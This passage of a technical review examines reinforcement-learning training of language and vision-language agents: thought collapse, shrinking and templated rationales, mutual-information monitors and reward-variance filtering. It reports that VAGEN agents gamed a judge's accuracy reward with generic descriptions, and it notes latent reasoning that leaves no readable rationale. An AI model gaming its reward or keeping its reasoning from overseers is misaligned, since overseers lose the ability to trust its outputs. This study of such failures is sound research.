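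Wei and colleagues reply that GTR did better than its teacher, GPT-4o. The 24-point result is weak evidence for this, but in the two-card game GPT-4o won only 79.0% of the time, well below GTR. Copying a teacher would not normally make an agent better than the teacher, so the reward must have contributed. GTR had no such advantage in ALFWorld. In the later experiments with Qwen, GPT-4o completed 42% of the household tasks by itself, while the agent trained on its corrections completed 16%.

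Wei and colleagues then tested the objection more directly by removing the outside teacher. Their GTR-Turbo method saves a copy of the agent after each update and merges the copies into one model. To merge them, it discards small changes to each weight, takes a majority vote on whether the weight should go up or down, and averages the changes that match the vote. The merged model played better and more steadily than the current agent, so it could serve as the teacher.

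In one version, the agent imitates rationales that the merged model generates. In the other, the agent generates its own rationale and loses reward to the extent that it assigns the text a higher probability than the merged model does. The second version is faster because the merged model only has to compute the probability of existing text, not generate new text.

The starting Qwen model won 22.0% of 24-point games. The first version raised this to 48.0% and the second to 53.5%, compared with 44.5% for GTR with GPT-4o. The second version took 89 hours and about $115 in extra computing, compared with 191 hours and $308 for GTR.

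So an agent can avoid thought collapse without any knowledge from a larger model. An ordinary KL penalty toward the original model did not give the same steady improvement, which suggests that the teacher has to improve along with the agent. But this version of Qwen already won more than a fifth of its games, partly because it had received supervised fine-tuning on a solver's solutions. Wei and colleagues warn that the method can fail when the starting success rate is below 5%. LLaVA started at 3.0%, so in the original experiment GPT-4o and the solver probably supplied knowledge that LLaVA could not have found by itself.

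### Why the ALFWorld scores don't match

RL4VLM scored 21.7% on ALFWorld in Zhai and colleagues' paper, and GTR scored 17% in Wei and colleagues'. The agents in the two papers received different information, so GTR's lower score doesn't mean that it is worse.

Zhai and colleagues showed the agent a picture and a text description of the scene, such as a list of everything on an open cabinet's shelves. An agent can do much of the task from that text and ignore the picture. Wei and colleagues found that models relied heavily on the descriptions, so they removed them and added a list of the agent's past actions. Under these conditions, the model scored 6% before reinforcement learning, 4% after training with RL4VLM and 17% after training with GTR. Only these figures allow a fair comparison of the methods. The scores of agents that play ALFWorld entirely in text, such as ReAct's, come from another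 version of the task.

### Describing the picture correctly

Many failures in the card games begin when the model misreads the picture. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* whether reinforcement learning improves how well a model sees or how well it uses what it sees. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and no outside teacher. Success in the two-card game rose from 1.56% to 81.25%, so a model can learn a short game even if it almost always fails at first.

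At intervals during training, the researchers trained a small classifier to read the card values from the internal signals of different parts of the model. From the image encoder's output, the classifier was at least 97.8% accurate even before reinforcement learning. The encoder's output therefore already contained the card values, but the part of the model that writes text had not been using them well. In a grid game with holes to avoid, the classifier's accuracy on the encoder's output stayed between 66% and 69%, while its accuracy on a middle layer of the language part rose from 81% to 92%.

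The trained models also answered questions about still pictures better, by up to about 11 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on expert games did not produce this improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that training slightly shifted attention from text to image tokens, with the measure for images rising from 0.340 to 0.358. When they artificially increased attention to image tokens in the untrained model, it showed part of the improvement, which is better evidence that attention contributes to the improvement than the shift alone.

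If the agent has the information but doesn't use it, a reward for describing the scene correctly might help. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B describe the current state, reason about its action and predict the next state. A judge model compared the description and the prediction with the simulator's record, and accurate text earned extra reward. This makes the text's accuracy part of the training objective, whereas the ordinary policy gradient has no term for it. The table shows average scores over five tasks, including grid puzzles, navigation and control of a robot arm.

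| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Actions only | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.67 |
| Description, reasoning and prediction | 0.76 |
| The same, with rewards for accuracy and credit by step | 0.82 |

As in Zhai and colleagues' study, how much a rationale helped depended on the task. Agents with and without free reasoning both scored 0.57 on Sokoban. In navigation, the agent with free reasoning scored 0.67 and the one without scored 0, below the untrained model's 0.24. The last row of the table combines two changes, but the accuracy reward alone also improved on the basic method.

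Scores from a judge had not helped Wei and colleagues' agent. One likely reason for the difference is that the judge in *VAGEN* could compare the agent's reasoning with the true state, while Wei and colleagues' judge had to assess the picture and the reasoning for itself. A simulator can supply the true state, which a camera in a real kitchen can't do. Later papers build on *VAGEN*'s approach, including *What You Think is What You See* (2026), which uses this kind of written world model to encourage exploration.

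It is less clear whether rewarding accurate descriptions would prevent thought collapse in long tasks. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents on several of the same tasks, allows at most three replies per attempt in Sokoban and four in navigation. By comparison, the 24-point game allows 20 steps, and an ALFWorld task can take more than 50.

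Some agents in the VAGEN study learned to cheat the accuracy reward by writing general descriptions that the judge accepted in many situations but that contained little about the current one. Replies became shorter and more uniform during training, whether or not the agent received the accuracy reward.

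## Grid puzzles: reasoning that shrinks during training

The shorter replies seen in the VAGEN study also appeared in text-only games, where a misread picture can't be the cause. In the RAGEN study, Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three small games and a 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop.

The Sokoban puzzles here have one box in a small walled grid, and the agent can't pull the box back if it gets stuck. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole, and each move goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time. The third game is a single-step bandit in which the agent sees the names of two arms, such as Phoenix and Dragon, and picks one. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15. Dragon gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is higher even though it usually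 gives less.

Training maximizes the expected return of a whole attempt. In Sokoban, the return includes 10 points for solving the puzzle, a point gained or lost depending on whether the box is on its target, and a penalty of 0.1 points per move. Frozen Lake gives 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Each batch has 16 attempts from each of eight starting situations. An attempt can have up to five replies, and each reply can contain several moves.

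### The Echo Trap

Success in the bandit and Sokoban tasks rose at first and later collapsed with both PPO and GRPO. The agent's wording also became less varied. Before training, the bandit agent wrote different guesses about what dragons and phoenixes stand for. By update 150, its replies opened with near-copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the Echo Trap. Training reinforces phrases that happened to precede a reward, so the model writes them more often and the next batch contains fewer alternatives to learn from.

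Dragon is always the right answer in this bandit, so repetition isn't necessarily a fault. The later fall in success is better evidence of a problem. Neither algorithm collapsed on WebShop, where the model started with high rewards, although training there lasted only 100 updates instead of 200.

The researchers looked for early warnings of collapse. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts from the same start fell sharply at about update 40, before the average reward collapsed and the gradients spiked at about update 90. After such a spike, even small changes to the weights could greatly change the model's behavior, and recovery was unlikely.

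The warning was less useful in the other games. In Sokoban, the spread and the average reward fell together near update 10. In the bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around update 70, but the average reward kept rising until about update 120. A low spread in the bandit may only mean that the agent is choosing Phoenix, whose payout never varies, whereas always choosing Dragon would give a standard deviation of 0.43.

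### Filtering by reward spread

Wang and colleagues used the same measure to choose what to train on. They computed the standard deviation of the 16 returns for each starting situation and updated the model only on the situations with the largest spread. This removes situations that give little training signal because all attempts have similar returns.

In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of situations delayed the collapse from about update 100 to 140, and keeping 50% prevented it for the whole run. GRPO benefited less. The default setting keeps 25%, which leaves two of the eight situations, or 32 attempts, for each update. The full method also drops the KL penalty and lets PPO raise the probability of a good reply further before clipping, so its better results aren't all due to filtering.

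In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues tested filtering more widely. They kept the smallest set of starting situations that accounted for a chosen share of the total variance in returns. With a 3B model and PPO, peak success rose from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in Frozen Lake. With GRPO, it rose from 12.1% to 21.1% in Sokoban but fell from 70.9% to 67.9% in Frozen Lake. To test the effect of spread more directly, they ranked the situations by the spread in their returns and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the ranking. Performance declined steadily from the highest quarter to the lowest.

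The spread in results across attempts is a useful guide only when it comes from differences in the agent's choices. When the researchers made the ice more random, filtering kept its advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80% and above, where luck can give two equally good attempts different results.

Spreading the same number of attempts over more starts is simpler than filtering and may help as much. In another Sokoban experiment, with eight starts and 16 attempts at each, filtering raised success from 15.6% to 23.6%. With 32 starts and four attempts at each, success was 24.2% without filtering and 27.4% with it.

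### How much the rationales shrank

The first RAGEN study reports the following average lengths, in tokens, over 200 updates. In the reversed bandit, the names suggest the wrong arm.

| Game and format | Start | Update 100 | Update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, with rationales | 66 | 26 | 18 |
| Bandit, without | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Reversed bandit, with rationales | 69 | 34 | 31 |
| Sokoban, with rationales | 307 | 105 | 90 |
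| Sokoban, without | 69 | 55 | 60 |

Wang and colleagues label these counts as the length of the reasoning block, but the counts for agents with no reasoning are also 12 and 60 tokens by the end. The counts therefore seem to include other text, presumably the action and its tags. Subtracting that text leaves a drop from about 53 tokens to 5 in the bandit and from about 239 to 30 in Sokoban. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of agent may write actions of different lengths, but it would mean that the reasoning agents had almost stopped writing out their reasoning.

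The same study compared agents trained with and without rationales. The table shows their success in tests of 256 games. The first two rows cover agents trained on the bandit, and the rest cover agents trained on Sokoban.

| Test | With rationales | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, new names | 100% | 81.3% |
| Reversed bandit | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban, new symbols | 18.8% | 26.2% |
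| Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Frozen Lake | 19.9% | 19.5% |

Rationales clearly helped with unfamiliar names in the bandit, where the model can use what it knows about words. In ordinary Sokoban, the agents with and without rationales differed by two puzzles out of 256. When letters replaced the usual symbols for walls and boxes, the agent without rationales solved 19 more puzzles. This is weak evidence that rationales did harm, because the gap is only about twice its standard error, which doesn't account for differences between training runs. The VAGEN study also found no benefit from free reasoning in Sokoban.

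### Late rewards and lucky successes

Wang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning shrank because rewards in multi-step tasks are too late and sparse to separate sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. In one Sokoban attempt from their paper, the agent starts directly below the box. It writes that it has reached the target and needs to push the target to the right. It then tries twice to move right, but a wall blocks it. Its next move, up, happens to push the box next to the target, and two replies later it solves the puzzle. An update based on the whole attempt can reinforce the false first rationale along with the moves.

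*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes the same credit assignment problem and notes that agents can fall back on fixed patterns that ignore the evidence. But this doesn't explain why the text gets shorter. If the reward doesn't distinguish good reasoning from bad, it gives the agent no incentive to keep or drop a long rationale.

The bandit is also a problem for the explanation that delayed rewards make replies shrink. Its reward comes immediately after the only action, yet replies shrank by 73%, compared with 71% in Sokoban. Rationales were useful in the bandit, so they didn't shrink because they were useless. A weaker version of the explanation could still hold, with noisy rewards as the cause instead of delayed ones, since the Dragon arm gives no reward three times out of four even when the agent chose it for a good reason.

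Reasoning can disappear even when a task has only one step and the reward isn't delayed. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) trained models to give a single judgment and found that reasoning length fell sharply after about 70 updates, once guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), replies shrank to nearly zero length when GRPO rewarded only the answer. Adding rewards for individual reasoning steps prevented this, which supports Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy even if delayed reward isn't the cause. The step rewards also needed a length penalty, because replies otherwise grew without limit.

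### A bias in the training algorithm

Another possibility is that the algorithm itself favors short text. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed PPO with a single reward at the end of a reply of $T$ tokens. When the GAE parameter $\lambda$ is below 1, the average loss is roughly proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $R$ is the reward minus the critic's last estimate. With $\lambda=0.95$ and $R=1$, this is −0.2 for a reply of 100 tokens and −0.05 for one of 400. PPO minimizes the loss, so they argue that it favors short replies after good results and long ones after bad results. The argument compares the losses of finished replies, whereas training changes the probabilities of tokens, so it suggests a direction without proving that training will follow it.

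In their experiments, a small reasoning model wrote longer answers when trained on four mathematics problems that it could never solve. When they trained it on eight problems from a standard dataset, its average answer on 500 test problems shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 81.0%. They did not penalize length.

RAGEN's Sokoban replies got shorter even though most attempts failed. The formula predicts longer replies when most attempts fail, but it doesn't apply here because RAGEN set $\lambda$ to 1. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that this setting may favor short replies whether they are right or wrong, and that it makes training noisier. Rerunning RAGEN with a lower $\lambda$ would be an easy way to check whether the setting explains the shorter replies.

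GRPO shortened replies in a different way. When every attempt at a problem failed, only the KL penalty still changed the weights, and replies shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because a shorter reply has fewer tokens on which to differ from the reference model.

### Easy tasks and small models

An agent that has mastered a task may need fewer words. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers from screenshots and uses 23 billion parameters at a time. During reinforcement learning on website tasks, its reasoning per step steadily shortened while its rewards rose. In games, where the trainers raised the difficulty in stages, the reasoning grew longer at each new level and then shrank as the agent adapted to it. Some of the training included length penalties, which may have contributed to the decline but would not explain the repeated rises.

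The reversed bandit fits this reading, since its misleading names made the task harder and the agent's replies stayed longer. Sokoban doesn't fit, because the agent lost most of its reasoning while it was still failing almost four puzzles in five and so still needed to reason.

The model may not have needed to write out its reasoning, though. Wang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on 1,000 solutions from a search program, which contained actions without written reasoning. That model solved 74.6% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 20.3% for reinforcement learning with filtering. In Frozen Lake the two methods were nearly equal, at 23% and 21.8%.

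Small models may also have little good reasoning to lose. In one Sokoban rationale, the 0.5B model proposes clearing a wall, which the rules don't allow. Larger models didn't do much better on the grid puzzles. In a printed attempt, a 7B model solves a puzzle that has one box, but writes about moving a second box and then a last one.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues later found that reasoning got shorter in every environment they plotted, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their plots include Sokoban with filtering, so filtering can improve play without keeping the reasoning from getting shorter. They now treat the shrinkage as a sign of template collapse, in which the reasoning stops depending on the situation.

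But a reward for completing a multi-step task doesn't always shrink written reasoning. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary GRPO to a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. Reasoning per attempt grew from 1,966 tokens to 2,573 in simulated science experiments, from 1,232 to 2,670 on WebShop, from 3,330 to 8,574 in tasks with everyday apps, and from 1,856 to 3,507 in answering questions with a search tool. Success rose in all four. The token counts cover whole attempts, so part of the growth could come from taking more steps. The model was also newer and larger than RAGEN's and had first learned from successful examples, and either difference could have affected the result.

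### Learning when to reason

If only some steps need thought, an agent can write less by reasoning only at those steps. RAGEN already let one rationale cover several moves. Success in Sokoban rose from 12.1% with one move per reply to 33.6% with up to six, then fell to 22.3% with seven. Part of the rise comes from having more moves available, because an agent limited to five one-move replies can't solve a puzzle that takes six moves.

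Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied agents in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, that could either write a new plan, which stayed in their context, or act on the existing one. A 70B Llama model prompted to plan at fixed intervals did best at an intermediate frequency. In a second game, about finding a path through a graph, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most often. When told to plan only if necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never.

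They describe the benefit of a new plan as the increase in expected future reward:

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[V(c_t,p_{\text{new}})-V(c_t,p_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the agent's context and $p$ is the plan it follows. Planning is worthwhile when this quantity exceeds the losses from generating extra text and changing plans too often. The agent never computes the formula. It has to learn the trade-off through PPO training on the game's reward, with an optional penalty for each planning token.

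An 8B Llama model couldn't learn this from reward alone. When the researchers started reinforcement learning from the original model, the agent that could plan did worse than one that only acted. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,024 games in which the 70B model planned every 2 to 12 steps. After this fine-tuning, the planning agent did better than an agent fine-tuned on the same actions without the plans. This supports the idea that poor reasoning hinders training, and it indicates that the problem lies as much in the quality of the first rationales as in the size of the model.

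Raising the penalty for planning made the agent plan less without hurting its play much. Paglieri and colleagues infer that the trained model had absorbed some of the planning into its weights. A person could still steer the trained agent by giving it written plans. With that help it collected diamonds, the game's final goal, which it never did on its own.

Cheng and colleagues use a successful attempt to find out which rationales the agent could have skipped. They delete the rationale $z_t$ and recompute $\ell$, the average log-probability per token, for the action at that step and every later one. The rationale counts as removable if

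$$\ell(a_j\mid\text{with }z_t)-\ell(a_j\mid\text{without }z_t)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every }j\ge t$$

For example, a plan written at step 3 may make the reasoning at step 4 unnecessary, but the plan itself has to stay because later actions depend on it. During reinforcement learning, the method stops rewards from reinforcing unnecessary reasoning and trains the model to end its reasoning immediately at steps that don't need it. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

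| Task | GRPO: success | GRPO: tokens per attempt | Selective: success | Selective: tokens per attempt | Steps without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 74.6% | 2,073 | 73.3% | 1,403 | 70% |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 2,702 | 53.4% | 535 | 56% |
| Everyday apps | 65.3% | 3,545 | 65.1% | 1,900 | 52% |
| Search questions | 35.8% | 2,163 | 35.0% | 822 | 6% |

Success stayed within 1.4 points of ordinary training in every task. In the science experiments, selective training made the agent reason at fewer steps but at greater length, and the average rationale grew from 132 to 273 tokens. Total reasoning can therefore fall even when the agent reasons more at the difficult steps, and it's impossible to tell from RAGEN's averages whether that happened there. In the search tasks, the agent still reasoned at nearly every step but used fewer reasoning tokens because its rationales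 were shorter.

Agents can also replace reasoning with interaction. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) gradually raised a web agent's limit to 30 steps per task, and its reasoning at each step became shorter as its attempts grew longer. Clicking a link can take less effort than working out where it leads. In Sokoban, a wrong push can be impossible to undo, so thinking ahead is more useful. *Thinking by Doing* (2025) rewarded agents for avoiding redundant actions, and they learned to solve some Sokoban puzzles in one reply instead of several.

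A model can also write little text and still do substantial computation. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) replaces the written rationale at intermediate steps with a fixed number of internal vectors, which the model computes before acting. This uses fewer tokens but leaves no rationale for people to read at those steps.

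## Reasoning that no longer depends on the situation

A rationale can stay long and varied while containing nothing specific to the agent's situation. Suppose a Sokoban agent writes "I should push the box toward the target and avoid the walls" in one puzzle and "The plan is to get behind the box and move it to its goal" in the next. Either sentence would fit either puzzle. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. It differs from thought collapse, in which the text itself becomes repetitive.

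People who train agents often monitor the entropy of the model's text, which measures how varied the text is. Wang and colleagues argue that entropy can look normal during template collapse.

### Entropy and mutual information

Let $X$ be the situation, meaning everything in the prompt, and let $Z$ be the rationale. The entropy $H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$ is the uncertainty about the text before anyone reads it. Two equally likely texts give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. $H(Z\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the situation. The difference between them is the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much the rationale reveals about the situation that produced it:

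$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

Suppose there are four equally likely situations, and in each one the model writes one of two equally likely rationales. If every situation has its own pair, there are eight possible rationales, so $H(Z)$ is 3 bits. Knowing the situation narrows these to two, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between situation and rationale is therefore 2 bits, just enough to identify one situation out of four. If all four situations share the same two rationales, the uncertainty is 1 bit whether or not the situation is known, so the mutual information is 0.

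| What the model writes | $H(Z)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z\mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each situation's own two rationales | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Half the time its own, half the time shared templates | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Two shared templates everywhere | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The usual entropy monitor tracks $H(Z\mid X)$, which is the same in the first and last rows. Halfway through the change it is higher than at the start, which could look like healthy exploration. Wang and colleagues plot a similar run, in which their estimate of mutual information fell early, entropy rose sharply, and the success rate declined only later.

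Monitoring entropy is still useful because it reveals the more familiar kind of collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, describes a run in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 updates as the agent stopped exploring.

Low mutual information isn't always a fault, either. In the Dragon and Phoenix bandit, the right argument never changes.

### Matching rationales to their situations

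Listing every possible rationale is impossible, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test. For each rationale the model wrote in a training batch, they compute the probability the model assigns it in every situation in that batch. A rationale is correctly matched if its probability is highest in the situation it came from. With 64 situations, random guessing would match 1.56% of rationales correctly. The test needs no second model or new text, because the model scores rationales it has already written.

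The table shows made-up scores for three Sokoban puzzles, A, B and C. Each score is the logarithm of a text's probability, so the highest is the one closest to zero.

| Rationale | In A | In B | In C | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A: "the box is left of the target" | −20 | −29 | −27 | A, correct |
| From B: "the box is above the target" | −31 | −22 | −30 | B, correct |
| From C: "the box is right of the target" | −26 | −28 | −21 | C, correct |
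| From A, template | −14.2 | −14.1 | −14.3 | B, wrong |
| From B, template | −13.8 | −13.9 | −14.0 | A, wrong |
| From C, template | −15.1 | −15.0 | −14.9 | C, correct |

The specific rationales score three out of three, while the templates score one out of three, the same as guessing. Templates are more probable overall, but this doesn't affect the result because the test compares scores only within a row.

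A second version measures how far the true situation is ahead. With $\ell_j$ as the score in situation $j$, $i$ as the true source and $P$ as the number of situations, the lead is

$$\ell_i-\log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}e^{\ell_j}$$

The lead is about 1.10 for the first specific rationale, close to the maximum of $\log 3$, and about 0 for the first template. Wang and colleagues usually divide the lead by the number of tokens in the rationale. The maximum then becomes $\log P$ divided by the length, so the measure can rise just because rationales get shorter, and they did get shorter in these experiments. The share of correct matches doesn't have this problem.

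A rationale can pass the test without being true, because an agent that always mistakes left for right still writes different text for different puzzles. An agent can also pass by copying the map and then adding a stock phrase. At later steps the prompt includes the agent's earlier rationales, so a phrase repeated from step 1 could reveal which puzzle the rationale at step 4 came from. Some versions of the test avoid this by using only the first step.

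Correct formatting doesn't show that reasoning still depends on the situation, since Wang and colleagues found runs with almost perfectly formatted replies but low mutual information. A rigid layout isn't evidence of collapse either. *R^3* (2026) trained a robot's reasoning with reinforcement learning and compared replies on the same 30 scenes before and after training. All 30 replies followed a rigid template after training, but the paper describes the reasoning as more deliberate and more aware of the robot's surroundings.

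### The proposed cause

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to groups of attempts with nearly equal returns. The part of the gradient that comes from the reward, $g_{\text{task}}$, has an upper limit in each situation $x$:

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\|^2\,\big|\,x\big]}$$

Here $z$ is the text the model wrote and $R$ is its return. The gradient is an average of advantages multiplied by gradients of log-probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size can't exceed the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes, which for the advantage is the standard deviation of the returns. If an agent earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, that standard deviation is 0.5 when it succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, so the limit on the gradient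 is a fifth as large in the second case if the other factor is unchanged.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) showed that the expected gradient nearly vanishes when rewards vary little, whether the average reward is high or low. This also happens under PPO.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus keep changing the weights even when the returns from a starting situation vary little. Wang and colleagues sorted starting situations into six groups by the variance of their returns. The task gradient grew from the lowest group to the highest, while the combined gradient of the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. They argue that updates from the low-variance groups pull rationales toward text that is fluent and varied but does not depend on the situation.

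The argument is easiest to follow for the entropy bonus, which rewards variety within a situation even when that variety is unrelated to the situation. In the four-situation example, mixing in shared templates raised $H(Z\mid X)$ from 1 bit to 2 and cut the mutual information from 2 bits to 1.

Noise adds to the problem. PPO measures the advantage against a critic's estimate, so if all 16 attempts at a puzzle return −1 when the critic's estimate was −0.4, each one gets an advantage of −0.6, even though nothing in the attempts shows that one reply is better than another. The resulting updates cancel out on average, but not in a sample of 16. This may explain why Wang and colleagues still found sizeable task gradients with almost no useful information in their lowest group. GRPO instead magnifies small accidental differences when it divides by a tiny standard deviation.

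Groups with equal returns are common outside these games. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found an unexpectedly high share of them when training Qwen models to use software tools.

### Training on one quarter at a time

Wang and colleagues test this explanation mainly through the Sokoban experiment, in which they trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each on a different quarter of the starting situations. The table gives the details.

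| Quarter | Variance of returns | Success | Mutual information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Nearly all of the drop in success occurs between the second and third quarters, where the variance also almost disappears. Entropy does not track either success or the mutual information measure.

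This experiment is good evidence that an agent learns more from situations where its attempts have different outcomes, but any account of policy gradients would predict that. Wang and colleagues call it direct causal evidence for their explanation. However, all four copies had the same KL and entropy terms, so the experiment can't show that those terms made the rationales generic. Repeating the lowest-quarter run with both terms switched off would test that directly.

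### What the filter achieved

The *RAGEN-2* filter is meant to remove these weak updates. Unlike the first RAGEN filter, it can keep a different number of starting situations at each update. If eight puzzles have variances of 6, 5, 4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the total is 15.5, and a filter set to cover 90% of it, or 13.95, keeps only the first three puzzles. In one Sokoban run, the filter kept an average of 3.2 out of eight.

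The table shows the highest success rate during training without the filter, then the change in percentage points with the filter. The four-task average also includes two kinds of mathematics problem. The ice in this version of Frozen Lake is much less slippery than in the first RAGEN study, because moves go in the chosen direction 98% of the time.

| Training | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | Average of four tasks |
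|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.9% (+16.0) | 67.0% (+10.9) | 67.6% (+6.9) |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% (+9.0) | 70.9% (−3.0) | 67.5% (+2.4) |
| Dr. GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% (−0.4) | 23.2% (+0.6) | 55.8% (+0.8) |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3% (+22.9) | 19.5% (0.0) | 14.0% (+5.5) |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4% (+4.9) | 85.0% (−0.6) | 77.3% (+4.1) |
| PPO, Llama3.2-3B | 24.4% (+18.8) | 84.6% (−0.2) | 73.6% (+5.3) |

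The paper reports an average gain of 3.7 points for GRPO, but its figures for the four tasks give an average gain of 2.4. Across all 40 combinations of task and training method, success rose in 30, fell in eight and stayed the same in two. The largest gains were for a vision-language model on Frozen Lake, where success with image input rose from 19.5% to 79.0%.

GRPO's fall on Frozen Lake is the only one larger than 1.2 points. With 512 test games per run, a difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance. But the filter lowered success by 5.0 points in a different batch layout, with 32 starts and eight attempts at each. Wang and colleagues note that the variances in that setting were fairly similar, so the filter had no clear group of uninformative situations to remove. They suggest checking this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. The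 ratio was 0.33 for the Frozen Lake run and above 1.1 for two Sokoban runs where the filter helped. Three settings are too few to establish a reliable cutoff.

The Dr. GRPO result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so low reward spread weakens its task gradient as the bound describes. If that were the main problem, the filter should have helped Dr. GRPO a good deal.

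The size of the filter's benefit is also uncertain. For Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, success rates with the 90% filter were 23.6%, 28.9% and 38% in different experiments in the paper, compared with 12.9% to 17% without it. Success was consistently higher with the filter, but a gain of a few points elsewhere in the results could be ordinary variation between runs.

### When differences in return come from luck

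The filter relies on different returns reflecting different choices, which is why it stopped helping on very slippery ice. Search agents have a less obvious form of the same problem. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), Zhao, Ding and colleagues found that the documents needed to answer 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions were missing from the standard Wikipedia collection. One trained agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing. It got 831 right on every attempt and the other 866 on only some. A filter based on reward spread would discard the 831 and favor the 866, which make up nearly 10% of the training set, even though success on them probably had little to do with searching. Adding the missing documents improved results by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training algorithm did.

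Skipping groups that have no gradient also has a limited benefit for the agent. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) proves that, under GRPO, replacing such groups with freshly sampled ones leaves the expected progress per attempt unchanged. If half the groups have no gradient, replacing them doubles the progress per update but also doubles the number of attempts. The proof doesn't cover Wang and colleagues' filter, which also removes groups with small gradients and doesn't sample replacements. Their filter cuts the time per update by 26% to 41%, because the program computes gradients for fewer attempts.

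A situation that is useless for training may become useful as the agent changes. Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, found that questions went back and forth between useless and useful, so they returned the useless ones to the pool instead of permanently discarding them.

### How well the measure tracks success

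Across runs with different filter settings, KL penalties and entropy bonuses, the best version of the mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. For the entropy measures, the correlation was between −0.11 and −0.14. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the runs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

The measure is a better guide than entropy, but a modest one. Its correlation of 0.39 means that it accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranking (0.39² ≈ 0.15). Some of that correlation may come from the filter, because the filter's strength varied between runs and it tended to raise both numbers.

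Another set of Sokoban runs shows how far the two can diverge. The runs used different criteria to select training situations. Matching accuracy is from the point in training when the success rate was highest. A run counts as collapsed if its success rate fell below 1% at any time.

| Criterion | Highest success | Matching accuracy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17% | 54% | Yes |
| Variance of returns | 38% | 84% | No |
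| Sum of rewards | 24% | 80% | Yes |
| Entropy | 20% | 41% | Yes |
| Length of the text | 16% | 91% | Yes |

The run with the most recognizable rationales still collapsed and had the lowest success. In the same series, a filter that kept every situation whose variance was at least a fifth of the largest reached 45% success with a matching accuracy of only 36%. Keeping only the half of the situations with the *smallest* variance gave 29% success, well below the 44% from keeping the other half. But it was still higher than the 17% from using every situation, which does not fit easily with the proposed cause.

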